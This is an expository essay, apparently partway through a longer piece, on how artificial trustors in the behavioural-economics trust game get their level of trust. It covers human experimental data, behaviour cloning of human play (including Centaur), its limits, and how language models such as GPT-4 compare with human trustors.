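# Imitating human play, learning from payoffs, or setting a target: three ways to give an artificial agent its level of trust

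## The trust game and what counts as a trust level

The trust game is an experiment from behavioural economics. One player, the trustor, receives some money and may send any part of it to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much of the larger sum to give back. The trustee can keep all of it, and in the basic version the two play only once. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the game in 1995, as the "investment game", to see how far people rely on a stranger's goodwill.

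An artificial agent can also play the trustor, in which case its training determines how much it sends. Suppose three developers each build such an agent. One trains it to imitate recorded human players. Another lets it play many games and reinforces whatever earned it money. The third specifies how trusting the agent should be and trains it towards that target. The three agents may well send different amounts from the same endowment. These amounts are easy to observe, but it is harder to know what they measure, and most of what researchers know about that comes from experiments on people.

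### One round, in dollars

In the 1995 version, both players start with $10. The trustor sends any whole number of dollars, from 0 to 10, to an anonymous trustee in another room. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee returns all, some or none of it. If the trustor sends *s* and the trustee returns *y*, the trustor ends with 10 − *s* + *y* and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* − *y*. If the trustor sends all $10 and gets $20 back, both players double their money to $20.

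Game theorists find the selfish solution by backward induction, working out the last move first and then what the earlier player would do given that move. The trustee moves last. Whatever *s* was, the trustee's payoff of 10 + 3*s* − *y* is largest at *y* = 0, so a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing. A trustor who foresees this faces a payoff of 10 − *s*, which is largest at *s* = 0, so the trustor sends nothing and both players end with $10. This outcome is equilibrium distrust, because neither player can do better by changing only their own move, though together they could have earned $20 more.

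The argument assumes that the trustee wants only money and that the trustor expects this. Cox (2004) emphasizes this point in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*. When real players send money, they contradict a model in which everyone is selfish, but they don't contradict game theory itself, which can also model players who care about each other's payoffs. The distinction matters for machines too, because a developer who trains an agent only on its own winnings has built in the assumption of selfishness.

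### Ten rounds

Researchers who want to watch trust grow or collapse use a repeated version of the game. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017) analyses a form in which the same two people play ten rounds. The trustor gets 20 units every round, the experimenter again triples what the trustor sends, and the trustee has no endowment. If the trustor sends *a* and the trustee returns *b*, the round pays 20 − *a* + *b* to the trustor and 3*a* − *b* to the trustee.

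The roles are unequal because a trustor who never sends anything still finishes the ten rounds with 200 units, while the trustee finishes with none. If the trustor instead sends all 20 units every round and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each finishes with 300.

Repeating the trust game doesn't produce trust between two selfish players who know which round is last. Suppose there are ten rounds. In round ten, the trustee would keep everything because the trustor has no later round in which to punish them, so the trustor sends nothing. Both players can work this out in advance, so nothing the trustee does in round nine can change what happens in round ten. The trustee would therefore keep everything in round nine too, and the trustor again sends nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If the players don't know which round is last, this reasoning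 has no starting point, but whether trust then pays depends on conditions that matter most in self-play.

### What people do

People do not play the equilibrium. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 trustors in the 1995 experiment sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of those 30, five sent the whole $10, six sent $5, and the rest sent amounts covering nearly every value between $1 and $8. Cox ran the same game with 32 other pairs in Arizona and got a higher average, $5.97, with a more uneven spread. Thirteen people sent everything, seven sent half, and six sent nothing. In the ten-round data that Hula and colleagues used, investments also averaged about half the endowment.

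Trustees varied even more. Of the 26 in Cox's experiment who received money, nine kept all of it. Among the 13 trustors who sent their whole $10, four got nothing back and three got $20. On average, trustors got back less than they sent, receiving $4.94 for $5.97 in Cox's experiment and $4.66 for $5.16 in the original one.

That loss became a profit when Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe repeated their experiment with new players who could read a summary of what earlier players had done. Trustors sent $5.36, hardly more than before, but trustees returned much more, $6.46, leaving trustors $1.10 ahead.

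In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants to find out what else affects how much people send and return. Trustors in Africa sent less than trustors in North America. Trustors also sent less when a random draw decided whether they would be paid, and when their partner was simulated. Trustees returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the multiplier was lower. The strict anonymity of the original design, which hid each player's choice even from the experimenter, made no significant difference.

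The result on simulated partners is weak evidence that people distrust machines. Johnson and Mislin found no such effect in *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the analysis with 84 replications. They also note that the experimenters in these studies generally told players that the simulated partner was a real person, and that many did not report checking whether the players believed it.

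The same earlier version reports that trustors sent 31% of their endowment on average in one replication and 76% in another. Differences in protocol accounted for about 40% of the variance in the amount sent. People therefore send close to half on average, but the average varies widely between experiments. Anyone who wants an agent to match human trust has to specify which people it should match and under which rules of the game.

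### Level, trustworthiness and policy

The *trust level* is the share of the endowment that the trustor sends, from 0 to 1. *Trustworthiness* is the share of the multiplied sum that the trustee returns. Both are measured as shares so that experiments with different stakes can be compared. For example, sending $5 out of $10 and sending 10 units out of 20 are both a trust level of 0.5.

In the second definition, "returned" could mean a share of what the trustee received or a share of what the trustor sent. If the trustor sends $5 and the trustee receives $15 and gives $5 back, she has returned 33% of what she received and 100% of what the trustor sent. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin divide the average amount returned by the average amount available to return, which is the amount sent after multiplication. By this measure, trustworthiness was about 30% in the original experiment,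 40% when players had seen the earlier results, and 28% in Cox's experiment.

The multiplier *m* also sets the *break-even return*, the share the trustee must return for the trustor to neither gain nor lose money. Each dollar sent becomes *m* dollars, so this share is 1/*m*, or a third when the experimenter triples the money and a half when the experimenter doubles it. A trustee who returns 40% therefore gives the trustor a profit in a tripling game but a loss in a doubling game. People also return a smaller share when the multiplier is low, which further reduces what trustors earn in a doubling game. A trust level copied from tripling games can therefore lose money in a doubling game, even with the same kind of partner.

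An agent's *trust policy* describes how it plays, which neither number does. The policy is the full rule that sets the amount to send, given the history of play and whatever the agent knows about its partner. Game theorists would call this a strategy. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define a strategy this way, as a function from what an agent knows of its partner's past actions to its current action.

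Two very different policies can have the same average level. Suppose one trustor sends 10 of 20 units every round. Another sends 20 in the first round, keeps sending 20 after each fair return, and stops for good after an unfair one. If half of the second trustor's partners are always fair and the other half cheat early enough, the second trustor also averages about 10 units a round. Someone who recorded only averages would call the two equally trusting. But when paired with a trustee who always keeps everything, the first loses 100 units over the ten rounds and the second loses 20.

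Real trustors are closer to the second kind, though more forgiving. Hula and colleagues show one exchange in which the trustor invested nothing in round four after a poor return in round three, and did the same in round seven after a poor return in round six. After a generous return in round eight, the trustor resumed investing at a low level, but the trustee kept everything in round ten. An earlier model of the game, which gave players a concern for fairness, some planning ahead and a guess about the partner's mind, could not reproduce this pattern. It overestimated total investment by about 40% for trustors whose partners had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often disrupts relationships. Hula and colleagues added a tendency to become irritated by disappointing returns and an extra value that some trustors put on money they had kept, which made the model fit people's choices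 much better. You could infer very little about these responses from a trust level of one half in round one.

Perret and colleagues make a more basic objection. They argue that the trust game confuses trust with cooperation, since sending money is a cooperative act and trust is only one of its possible causes. They would rather measure trust by how little an agent checks up on its partner. In their model, an agent at first monitors every move, which reduces its payoff. Once the partner has behaved well often enough, the agent cooperates without looking, apart from an occasional check. This measure is sensible where checking reduces the agent's payoff, but it doesn't apply to the standard trust game, where the agent sees the trustee's return without having to check. The objection about causes still holds, however. A "trust level" describes what the agent did with its money, and other evidence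 is needed to establish why.

### Several reasons for the same five dollars

The simplest trustor wants as much money as possible on average and expects the trustee to return a share *r* of whatever arrives. In the tripling game, each dollar sent brings back 3*r* dollars, for a gain of 3*r* − 1, so the trustor should send everything if *r* is above one third and nothing if it is below. This trustor would never send an intermediate amount such as $5, but many people do, so at least one other factor must affect their choices.

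A trustor who sends $5 of $10 may still be acting on a belief about how much will come back. The share a trustor can expect back may depend on the amount sent, as it did in the 1995 experiment. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, a profit of $2.17, while those who sent $10 got back $10.20, a profit of 20 cents, though these averages come from only eleven people. A trustor who guessed this pattern would send $5 out of self-interest. Dislike of risk can also lead a trustor to send $5, since it keeps half of the money safe. So can a dislike of being betrayed, which is a reluctance to be let down by a person, beyond the reluctance to lose the money. And a generous trustor might send $5 with no thought of getting it back, since each dollar the other person receives costs the trustor only 33 cents.

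A single amount does not show which of these motives produced it. To separate them, researchers have to change the game so that one motive no longer applies, then measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Cox did this for generosity. In his comparison game, the trustor had the same $10 and any money sent was still tripled, but the other player could not return any of it, so it was a gift. The thirty people who played this version sent $3.63 on average, against $5.97 in the full trust game. Nineteen of them gave something, but only four gave everything, compared with thirteen in the full game. Cox counts the $2.34 difference as trust, and it is statistically significant (*p* = 0.010, one-tailed). On these averages, people would have sent about 60% of the money they send in a trust game even if they could get nothing back.

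Cox ran a similar test for trustees. In a third game, they received the same sums, but no trustor had chosen to send the money, so there was no kindness to repay. They gave the other player an average of $2.06, compared with $4.94 in the full game, and Cox attributed the difference to reciprocity.

Different people played each game, so the subtraction gives the average size of the gift across a group, not the size of any one person's gift. Cox also reports a referee's deeper worry that players may not keep the same preferences from game to game, and that games that look alike on paper may call up different norms. Detemple (2024) gives this worry some support in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*. He asked players directly how they saw the situation and found that they perceived the same game in quite different ways, partly depending on which game they had played before.

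Cox's result for trustors has nevertheless held up. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2017), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, reran the three games with online workers, and Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, did so with American participants on the recruitment site Prolific. Both replicated the trust result but not the reciprocity result. The evidence that people send more when a return is possible is therefore much stronger than the evidence that trustees are repaying a favour.

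Taking generosity out still leaves belief, risk and betrayal mixed together. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) separated betrayal from the other two in *Trust, risk and betrayal*. Their trustor chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 if the trustee honoured the trust and $8 if not. They asked how likely the $15 would have to be for the trustor to prefer the gamble, rather than whether the trustor would take it. The answer doesn't depend on how trustworthy the trustor thinks people are, so it doesn't measure belief.

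Someone who cares only about average money should answer 2/7, or about 0.29, because 2/7 × 15 + 5/7 × 8 = 10. In general the answer is

(U(sure) − U(bad)) / (U(good) − U(bad)),

where U is how much the person values each outcome. The worse the bad outcome feels, the higher the probability that the person demands.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked the question in three settings with the same payoffs for the person deciding. When a lottery settled the outcome and nobody else was involved, the average answer was 0.37. When the lottery also paid a passive second person, the average was 0.32, which is not a significant change. When the second person made the choice instead, the average rose to 0.54. The odds were identical in all three settings, and only the source of the bad outcome differed. If people value money in proportion to its amount, the rise from 0.32 to 0.54 means they treat a betrayal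 that leaves them with $8 as roughly $3.50 worse than bad luck that leaves them with $8.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same general pattern in six countries, from Brazil to Oman, though the samples were small, with between 25 and 31 deciders in each setting. The reason for the gap is less certain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser admit that their data would also fit a dislike of giving up control, or of putting a stranger in an awkward position. They prefer betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who let them down, which none of the rival explanations predicts. That seems right to me, unless one insists on the word "betrayal", since people show some extra reluctance to depend on a person, whatever its exact source.

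 To put that more plainly, depending on a person carries some extra cost, and these experiments do not settle exactly why.

Group comparisons like these can be misleading about individuals. Houser et al. (2010) point out that a group's choices might look the same in a trust game and in a lottery even if each person's appetite for risk was unrelated to their willingness to trust. Profit doesn't explain trust well either. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf et al. (2006) note that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments.

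These designs can also be used to test artificial agents. A developer can put an agent in Cox's comparison game, where no return is possible, and see whether it still sends anything. If it does, that amount is not a bet on the partner. The developer can also replace the trustee with a lottery that has the same odds and see whether the amount sent changes. Each motive corresponds to something in the agent's construction: a forecast of the partner's returns, a penalty on uncertain outcomes, an extra penalty on being cheated, or a weight on the partner's payoff. Which of these an agent has, if any, depends on how it learned.

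### The training terms

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its action in each situation. In modern systems, it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network's weights. In a trust policy, the situation is the state of a trust game and the action is an amount to send.

A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting and is trained to increase. The designer chooses how to calculate it. In the trust game, the obvious choice is the agent's own money, but the designer could also add a share of the partner's money or subtract an amount for each betrayal.

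In *behaviour cloning*, the designer collects records of people playing and trains the policy without a reward to predict what they did in each situation. If half of the recorded players sent $5 in some situation, a well-trained clone sends $5 there about half the time.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no human records. The agent tries actions, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more than expected. Its trust level then depends on its training partners, because a trustor profits from sending to generous trustees but not to selfish ones.

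In *self-play*, those partners are copies or earlier versions of the agent. The trustor and trustee learn at the same time, so the return the trustor is trying to predict changes during learning.

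## Cloning human play, and what the copy leaves out

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to predict how much a human player would trust, so the training does not depend on whether a recorded choice earned or lost money.

### The cloning objective

Write *h* for everything a player knew before a move (the history), *a* for the amount the player sent, and π(*a* | *h*) for the probability that the clone gives to that amount. With *N* recorded decisions, training maximises the average

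(1/*N*) Σ log π(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*).

The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the clone gave the player's actual choice a probability of 50%, it scores −0.69 on that decision. At 1% it scores −4.6, and at zero it scores minus infinity. Machine-learning researchers usually flip the sign, call the result the cross-entropy loss, and minimise it.

To see which clone would score best, take all the records that share one history, and let *p*(*a*) be the fraction of those people who sent *a*. The clone's average score on them is Σ *p*(*a*) log π(*a*), which can be split into two parts:

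Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) − Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*)/π(*a*)].

Training can't change the first sum, which depends only on how people played. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when π(*a*) equals *p*(*a*) for every amount. The ideal clone therefore reproduces the human proportions exactly, so if 41% of people sent everything, it sends everything 41% of the time.

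The formula does not distinguish considered choices from bad ones. Some players pick round numbers out of habit or misread the instructions, and some may send less to partners with foreign names. The ideal clone reproduces the resulting choices at the same rates as the players.

Real networks only approximate ideal imitation. The largest attempt so far is probably Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and trained a small set of added weights to predict the choices. They computed the loss only at the human responses, so the model was not trained to predict the wording of the instructions. They made only one pass through the data because longer training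 led to overfitting, where a network fits its training data more closely but predicts new data less well.

Centaur's average loss on participants outside the training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the unmodified language model and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, while the unmodified model gave it about 56%.

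### Sampling, the likeliest action and the mean

A clone outputs probabilities, but a trustor has to send a specific amount, so the developer has to decide how to choose an amount from those probabilities. If half of the recorded people send all $10 and the other half send nothing, a perfect clone gives each of those actions a 50% probability.

If the developer samples from the clone, it sends $10 half the time and nothing otherwise, as the people did. If the developer always takes the most likely action, the clone always sends $10 when 51 of 100 people sent $10, and always sends nothing when only 49 did, so two people's choices could move the trust level from 1 to 0. If the developer takes the mean, the clone sends $5 every time, even though none of the people sent that amount.

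Developers can accidentally train an agent to choose the mean amount. If they train a network to output a single amount *x* and penalise the squared error, the average penalty in this example is ½*x*² + ½(10 − *x*)², which is smallest at the mean, *x* = 5.

The choice also affects earnings. If a trustee returns half of the $30 after full trust but keeps any smaller sum, a clone that samples gains $5 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $2.50 on average. The clone that sends the mean loses $5 every time. The two earn the same on average only if the trustee returns a fixed share of whatever arrives.

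Real data are less extreme, but the three methods still give different trust levels. In Cox's Arizona experiment, the most common choice among trustors was to send everything. A clone of those trustors that always takes the most likely action has a trust level of 1, while the trustors themselves averaged 0.6.

Sampling is riskier in a repeated game if the clone ignores its own earlier moves. Suppose that half of the people send all $10 in each of ten rounds and the other half never send anything. A clone that ignores the history chooses between these two moves at random each round, so its chance of matching any recorded person over ten rounds is 1 in 512. A clone that uses the history keeps investing after one full investment, because everyone in the data who sent $10 in round one sent it again in round two. Only its first move is random, and it repeats that move for the rest of the game.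 This copies the group faithfully, but a developer who wanted one predictable agent gets one that invests everything in some games and nothing in others.

### Early copies of repeated play

Some of the first work on copying human game play at scale used the prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

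Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, gathered 168,386 human decisions from earlier experiments and kept 8,257 sequences of nine moves. They trained several simple learning algorithms on 8,000 of these, rewarding an algorithm whenever it made the same choice as the human. This is imitation, though it uses a reward instead of the log-probability objective. In the human data, cooperation fell from around 70% to around 40% as the game went on. The algorithms that followed this decline best ignored the history of play. The reinforcement learning algorithms, which plan for later rewards, all ended up defecting.

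Lin and colleagues took this as a hint that people may ignore context when they play. Cooperation rates are weak evidence for that, since an algorithm can follow the average decline without reacting to its partner. In trust-game terms, it could match the trust level and still have the wrong trust policy. Two of the algorithms they tested had learned nothing and cooperated at random half the time, yet their prediction errors were low because that rate happened to be near the human average.

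Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) came closer to cloning in a second paper on the same decisions, *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*. They trained a very small network with a memory to predict each person's next move from both players' earlier ones. Although they always took the network's most likely action, the result still matched the average cooperation rate closely. This is presumably because most next moves are fairly predictable from how a pair has been playing, so sampling from the network's predictions would usually give the same action. A single round between strangers provides no such history.

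The network's average error on individual sequences was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard statistical model and 0.75 for the previous best method. The 0.75 figure is somewhat suspect because, if Lin and colleagues scored moves as 0 or 1, it is worse than guessing. Outperforming that method would then be weak evidence of the network's accuracy.

A developer can't use either paper to decide how much an agent should send in a trust game, because players in the prisoner's dilemma have only two options and nobody has to move first.

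### The argument that a clone has human trust

A developer with a well-fitted clone may want to say that it trusts as people do. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The records cover the situations that the clone will meet.
2. The clone's partners are of the same kind as the partners in the records.
3. The recorded people form one population, so there is a single human policy to copy.
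4. An agent that acts as people act does so for the same reasons.

All four can fail, and a good fit to held-out records of the same experiment would reveal none of the failures.

### Histories that the records lack

A few hundred people are plenty to cover a single round with $10, because there are only eleven possible amounts and one history, the empty one. In the ten-round game, with 20 units a round, a single round can end in 651 different ways, so there are about 424,000 possible histories after two rounds and 276 million after three. No experiment comes near covering them, so for most of the game the clone has to generalise from similar histories.

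A clone is trained only on histories produced by people, but when it plays, its own moves become part of the history it responds to. Suppose that in each round it has a 5% chance of doing something no person would do there. If these slips had no after-effects, it would go wrong in an average of 0.5 rounds out of ten. In the worst case, one slip leads to a history unlike those in its training, and it never recovers. It then goes wrong in an average of 2.4 rounds out of ten, or 81 out of 100 in a longer game. Researchers who study imitation call this compounding error, or drift.

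In a trust game, drift might start when a clone that has sent 20 units and received a fair return then sends 1 because of an unlucky random draw. No recorded trustor did that after a fair return. The annoyed trustee returns nothing, and the history now resembles those of pairs whose relationship had broken down. The clone imitates the trustors in those pairs and sends very little. Trust breaks down after one stray move, even though each later move is a reasonable imitation of a human player.

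A good clone can run on its own responses for a while without drifting. Binz and colleagues tested this by feeding Centaur's responses back into it. In a task where players choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people 52.78. In another task, people learn in two distinct ways or in some mixture of them, and the simulated runs showed the same two-peaked pattern, so a clone needn't reduce a divided population to its average. But both tasks are for one player, so they don't test whether a clone drifts when a partner can react badly to its choices.

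Developers can also run copies in settings that the records never covered, sometimes on purpose. Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni (2010), in *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks*, had 108 Italian students play ten rounds of the trust game with a new random partner each time. The students sent 3.48 of 10 units on average and returned 2.79, about 27% of the tripled sum. The researchers then made a simple copy of each student. As a trustor, the copy sends

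α + β × (what came back last time − what it sent last time),

where α is that student's basic willingness to send and β is the strength of the reaction to the last result. A copy with α = 3 and β = 0.2 that sent 4 and got 2 back would next send 2.6. As a trustee, each copy returns a fixed share of its money. Run in the original set-up, the copies sent 3.57 on average and returned 2.76, which is very close.

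Boero and colleagues then placed the copies in longer games and in networks. Cooperation rose little in fixed networks but substantially once copies could drop bad partners and find new ones. It rose because cooperative copies played each other more often, which is plausible for people too. But the copies can't change their conduct to avoid being dropped. No student in the experiment could lose a partner by returning too little, so the fixed share describes people who didn't face that risk. Real trustees would probably return more if they could lose a partner, so the simulation may well understate the benefit of choosing partners.

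### Partners of another kind

Most recorded trustors played with people. A clone may play with other machines, and the people it plays with may know it is a machine. Humans play differently in both situations.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, measured the effect in an online experiment with 2,905 players. In some cases ChatGPT made the partner's decision, though a real participant still received that partner's money. When the partner decided in person, 74% of trustors trusted, and when ChatGPT decided, 62% did. (The preprint, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, has 73% and 62%.)

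These figures are shares of people, not trust levels. The trustor had 5 units and could send either 2 of them or none, so the average trust level was about 0.30 towards people and 0.25 towards ChatGPT. Because of this gap, a developer could produce two clones with different trust levels from the same pool of participants by choosing which decisions to train on. A clone trained on decisions made without knowing whether the other player was a person or ChatGPT would have about the same level as one trained on decisions towards people, because participants behaved much the same in both cases.

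Trustees also returned less when ChatGPT made the decision to trust them, an average of 2.35 of the 6 units compared with 2.55 when a person did. Sending 2 units therefore earned an average profit of 0.35 when ChatGPT decided and 0.55 when a person decided. A clone of human trustors that plays openly as a machine would copy a level of trust suited to the higher returns that human trustors received.

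These gaps may be exaggerated, because participants who knew who would decide answered the same question twice, once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT. Changing one detail between the questions may encourage people to treat it as important. The direction of the gaps still fits other work. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people play more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial.

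Results from Centaur hint at what happens in the opposite direction, when a copy of people has to anticipate a machine. Binz and colleagues tested it on a study in which participants predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial agent in four economic games. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. They count this in its favour, since the people in the original study showed the same weakness and a model of people should share it. But an agent with human expectations would often misjudge what its partners will return if it had to act as a trustor among machines.

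The ChatGPT result also measures group discrimination. Trustors knew only what kind of decision-maker would take each decision, and they trusted one kind less. Their caution didn't reflect any obvious difference in behavior. Dvorak and colleagues showed pairs of decisions to 647 other people, who could pick out ChatGPT's choices in the trust game no better than chance.

A clone that is given the partner's group will copy such a difference, whether the groups are humans and machines or people of different origins. Deleting the group label from the records spreads the distrust over everyone instead of removing it. If the two kinds of partner in this experiment had been equally common, a clone without the label would trust both 68% of the time. And if anything else in the records reveals the group, such as a name or a style of writing, the clone can still learn the original difference.

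### One population or several

How people treat artificial agents also depends on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each participant played either a one-round trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

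What people study may also matter. Boero and colleagues attributed their students' low investments to their studying business and economics, subjects whose students tend to cooperate less in experiments. Pooling such data with other data doesn't solve the problem, because the larger experiment dominates the average. Their experiment contains 540 trustor decisions and Cox's has 32. A clone trained on both, with nothing to tell it which experiment a record came from, would send about 36% of its endowment on average. That is almost exactly the Italian students' level, and the Arizona players' decisions barely change it.

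People may even change their play because they know it will train a machine. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The researchers told some participants that an AI would learn from their decisions. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' university faculty, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this reduced their winnings. They kept doing so after hearing that the training had ended.

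The ultimatum game isn't a trust game. In a trust game, people might send more to teach the machine to be trusting, or less to make it careful. The developer would then be recording a mix of what people want a machine to do and what they would normally do themselves. Some developers might prefer that, but it is a different target from human trust.

Even within one group of people, the average can describe almost nobody. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) studied this variety using 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, including both roles in the trust game. They described a type of player to the language model GPT-4.1 with a few numbers, such as "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and let it choose, without training a network on the human decisions. Then they searched for the mixture of types whose choices came closest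 to the spread of human choices in each role.

When the model was given no description of a player type, its choices generally clustered on one or two options. A mixture of types that differed only in risk aversion came much closer to human choices in every role. When the types varied in three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust), the simulated and human choices largely overlapped in most games. A model can therefore reproduce the spread of human choices by mixing quite different players, none of which represents the rest.

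A model can clearly get the distribution of trust in a group right, which is the easier task, and still be wrong about many of the people in it. Jackson and colleagues also looked at 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, and asked whether one type could account for all of a person's choices. For 448 of them, about a quarter, every type was off by more than 10% of the available range on average. Most of the data came from classrooms, often with no money at stake, which could have made some players careless.

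Centaur is less informative on this point. Binz and colleagues note that their data come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and contain little about individual differences. They list economic games among the areas they still want to add. Centaur predicted choices well in an economic-games experiment outside its training data, but that is evidence of general ability, and a developer can't infer from it how much a clone would trust or whose level of trust it would copy.

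### The same amount for different reasons

Even if the developer has dealt with all of this, and the clone sends what the right people would send to the right partners, it may not have their reasons for doing so. This matters when the game changes.

Trustees offer the clearest example. *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* describes two motives that could make people return money. Some people dislike unequal outcomes, while others want to avoid the guilt of letting someone down. A trustor might send all 10 tokens, believing that the experimenter will multiply them by four and hoping to get half of the 40 back. If the multiplier really is four, both kinds of trustee return 20, the first to make the shares equal and the second to meet the trustor's hopes. Their behaviour is therefore identical in the data from such games used to train a clone.

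Now suppose the true multiplier is six and only the trustee knows it. A trustee who dislikes inequality returns 30 of the 60 tokens, while one who wants to avoid guilt still returns 20, because the trustor expects no more. The old records don't show which amount the clone should return. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* used a trust game with a hidden multiplier to study motives for reciprocity that ordinary trust games tend not to separate.

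The same gap appears on the trustor's side. Of the five traits Jackson and colleagues tried, risk aversion gave the best single-trait fit to the human trustors, ahead of trust itself. But a dislike of risk alone doesn't explain the extra reluctance to depend on a person that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that a good fit doesn't show what motivates people. The word "risk" in a prompt can produce the right amounts for reasons that have little to do with how people feel about risk.

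Centaur's critics make this objection more generally. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who compare only outputs could rate a system that thinks as equivalent to one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it lacks a proposed mechanism for producing the choices. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from humans.

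Binz and colleagues have two kinds of evidence in their favor. Centaur kept predicting well when they changed a task's cover story, added a third option to a two-option task, or moved to logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of training. Its internal activity also predicted human brain activity better after the training. The first kind matters more for trust because it concerns what a copy does when conditions change. The critics seem to be right that neither kind shows that Centaur chooses for human reasons. Centaur's failure to predict artificial players doesn't show this either, since a model trained on artificial play might have failed to predict humans.

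How much this matters depends on what the clone is for. If it only stands in for human partners while another agent is trained, matching the amounts people send may be enough, as long as the game stays the same. If the developer wants to release it into new situations, it also needs to respond to changes as people do. Cox's comparison game, in which people sent about 40% less because nothing could come back, would be a good test. A clone trained only on ordinary trust games has no examples of a game without returns, so it might reduce the amount it sends to the same extent or send as much as before. Adding Cox's records to the training data would correct its play in that game, but the same doubt would arise the next time the rules changed.

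## Trust that language models take from human text

Language models also learn to imitate people, but they imitate what people write rather than how people play a game. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It maximises the same log-probability score that a behaviour clone does, but on very different data. The text includes novels, fraud warnings, forum arguments and economics papers, and hardly any of it records what someone sent to a partner in a particular situation.

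In a second stage, developers tune the model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its answers. This may well affect how it plays, since a model tuned to be agreeable could also be generous. But the developers are trying to get useful answers, not to set a level of trust. When a chatbot plays the trustor, the amount it sends therefore derives from people only indirectly, and nobody planned it. The amount also doesn't reflect any definite population, whereas the makers of a clone like Centaur can at least list the experiments it learned from.

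### GPT-4 in the human experiments

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, ran the first systematic comparison of language models with human trustors. They tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and six smaller open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. GPT-4 wrote 53 characters, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and every model played all of them. Before naming an amount, the model had to write out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions.

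The researchers chose six games that other teams had run with people, including Cox's trust game, his gift version of it, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser's games with stated odds. In the trust game, GPT-4 sent $6.90 of its $10 on average, compared with about $6 for Cox's participants. Vicuna-7b, one of the smallest models, sent the most, and a version of GPT-3.5 sent the least.

In the gift version, where the other player can't return anything, GPT-4 sent $6.30 and people sent $3.60. GPT-4 sent 60 cents more in the trust game (*p* = 0.05, one-tailed), which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that it anticipates reciprocity as people do. People also send more when a return is possible, but by Cox's subtraction that possibility accounts for about 40% of what they send in a trust game and only about 9% of what GPT-4 sends. GPT-4 sent close to the human amount in the trust game, but most of its money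 looks like a gift. Llama2-13b did not send more when a return was possible.

GPT-4 did better in the games with stated odds. It trusted more often as the chance of a good outcome rose, and its curve was closer to the human curve than the other models' curves were. Vicuna-13b did not tend to trust more often as the odds improved.

In another pair of games, the trustor could take a fixed sum or accept a 46% chance of a better result. When that chance depended on a person, 54% of human players and 72% of GPT-4's characters accepted it. When it was a plain gamble, 29% of the humans and 21% of the characters did. GPT-4 again matched the direction of the human difference, but the human evidence is divided, since Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery. Reproducing one of these results therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has captured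 anything general about human trust.

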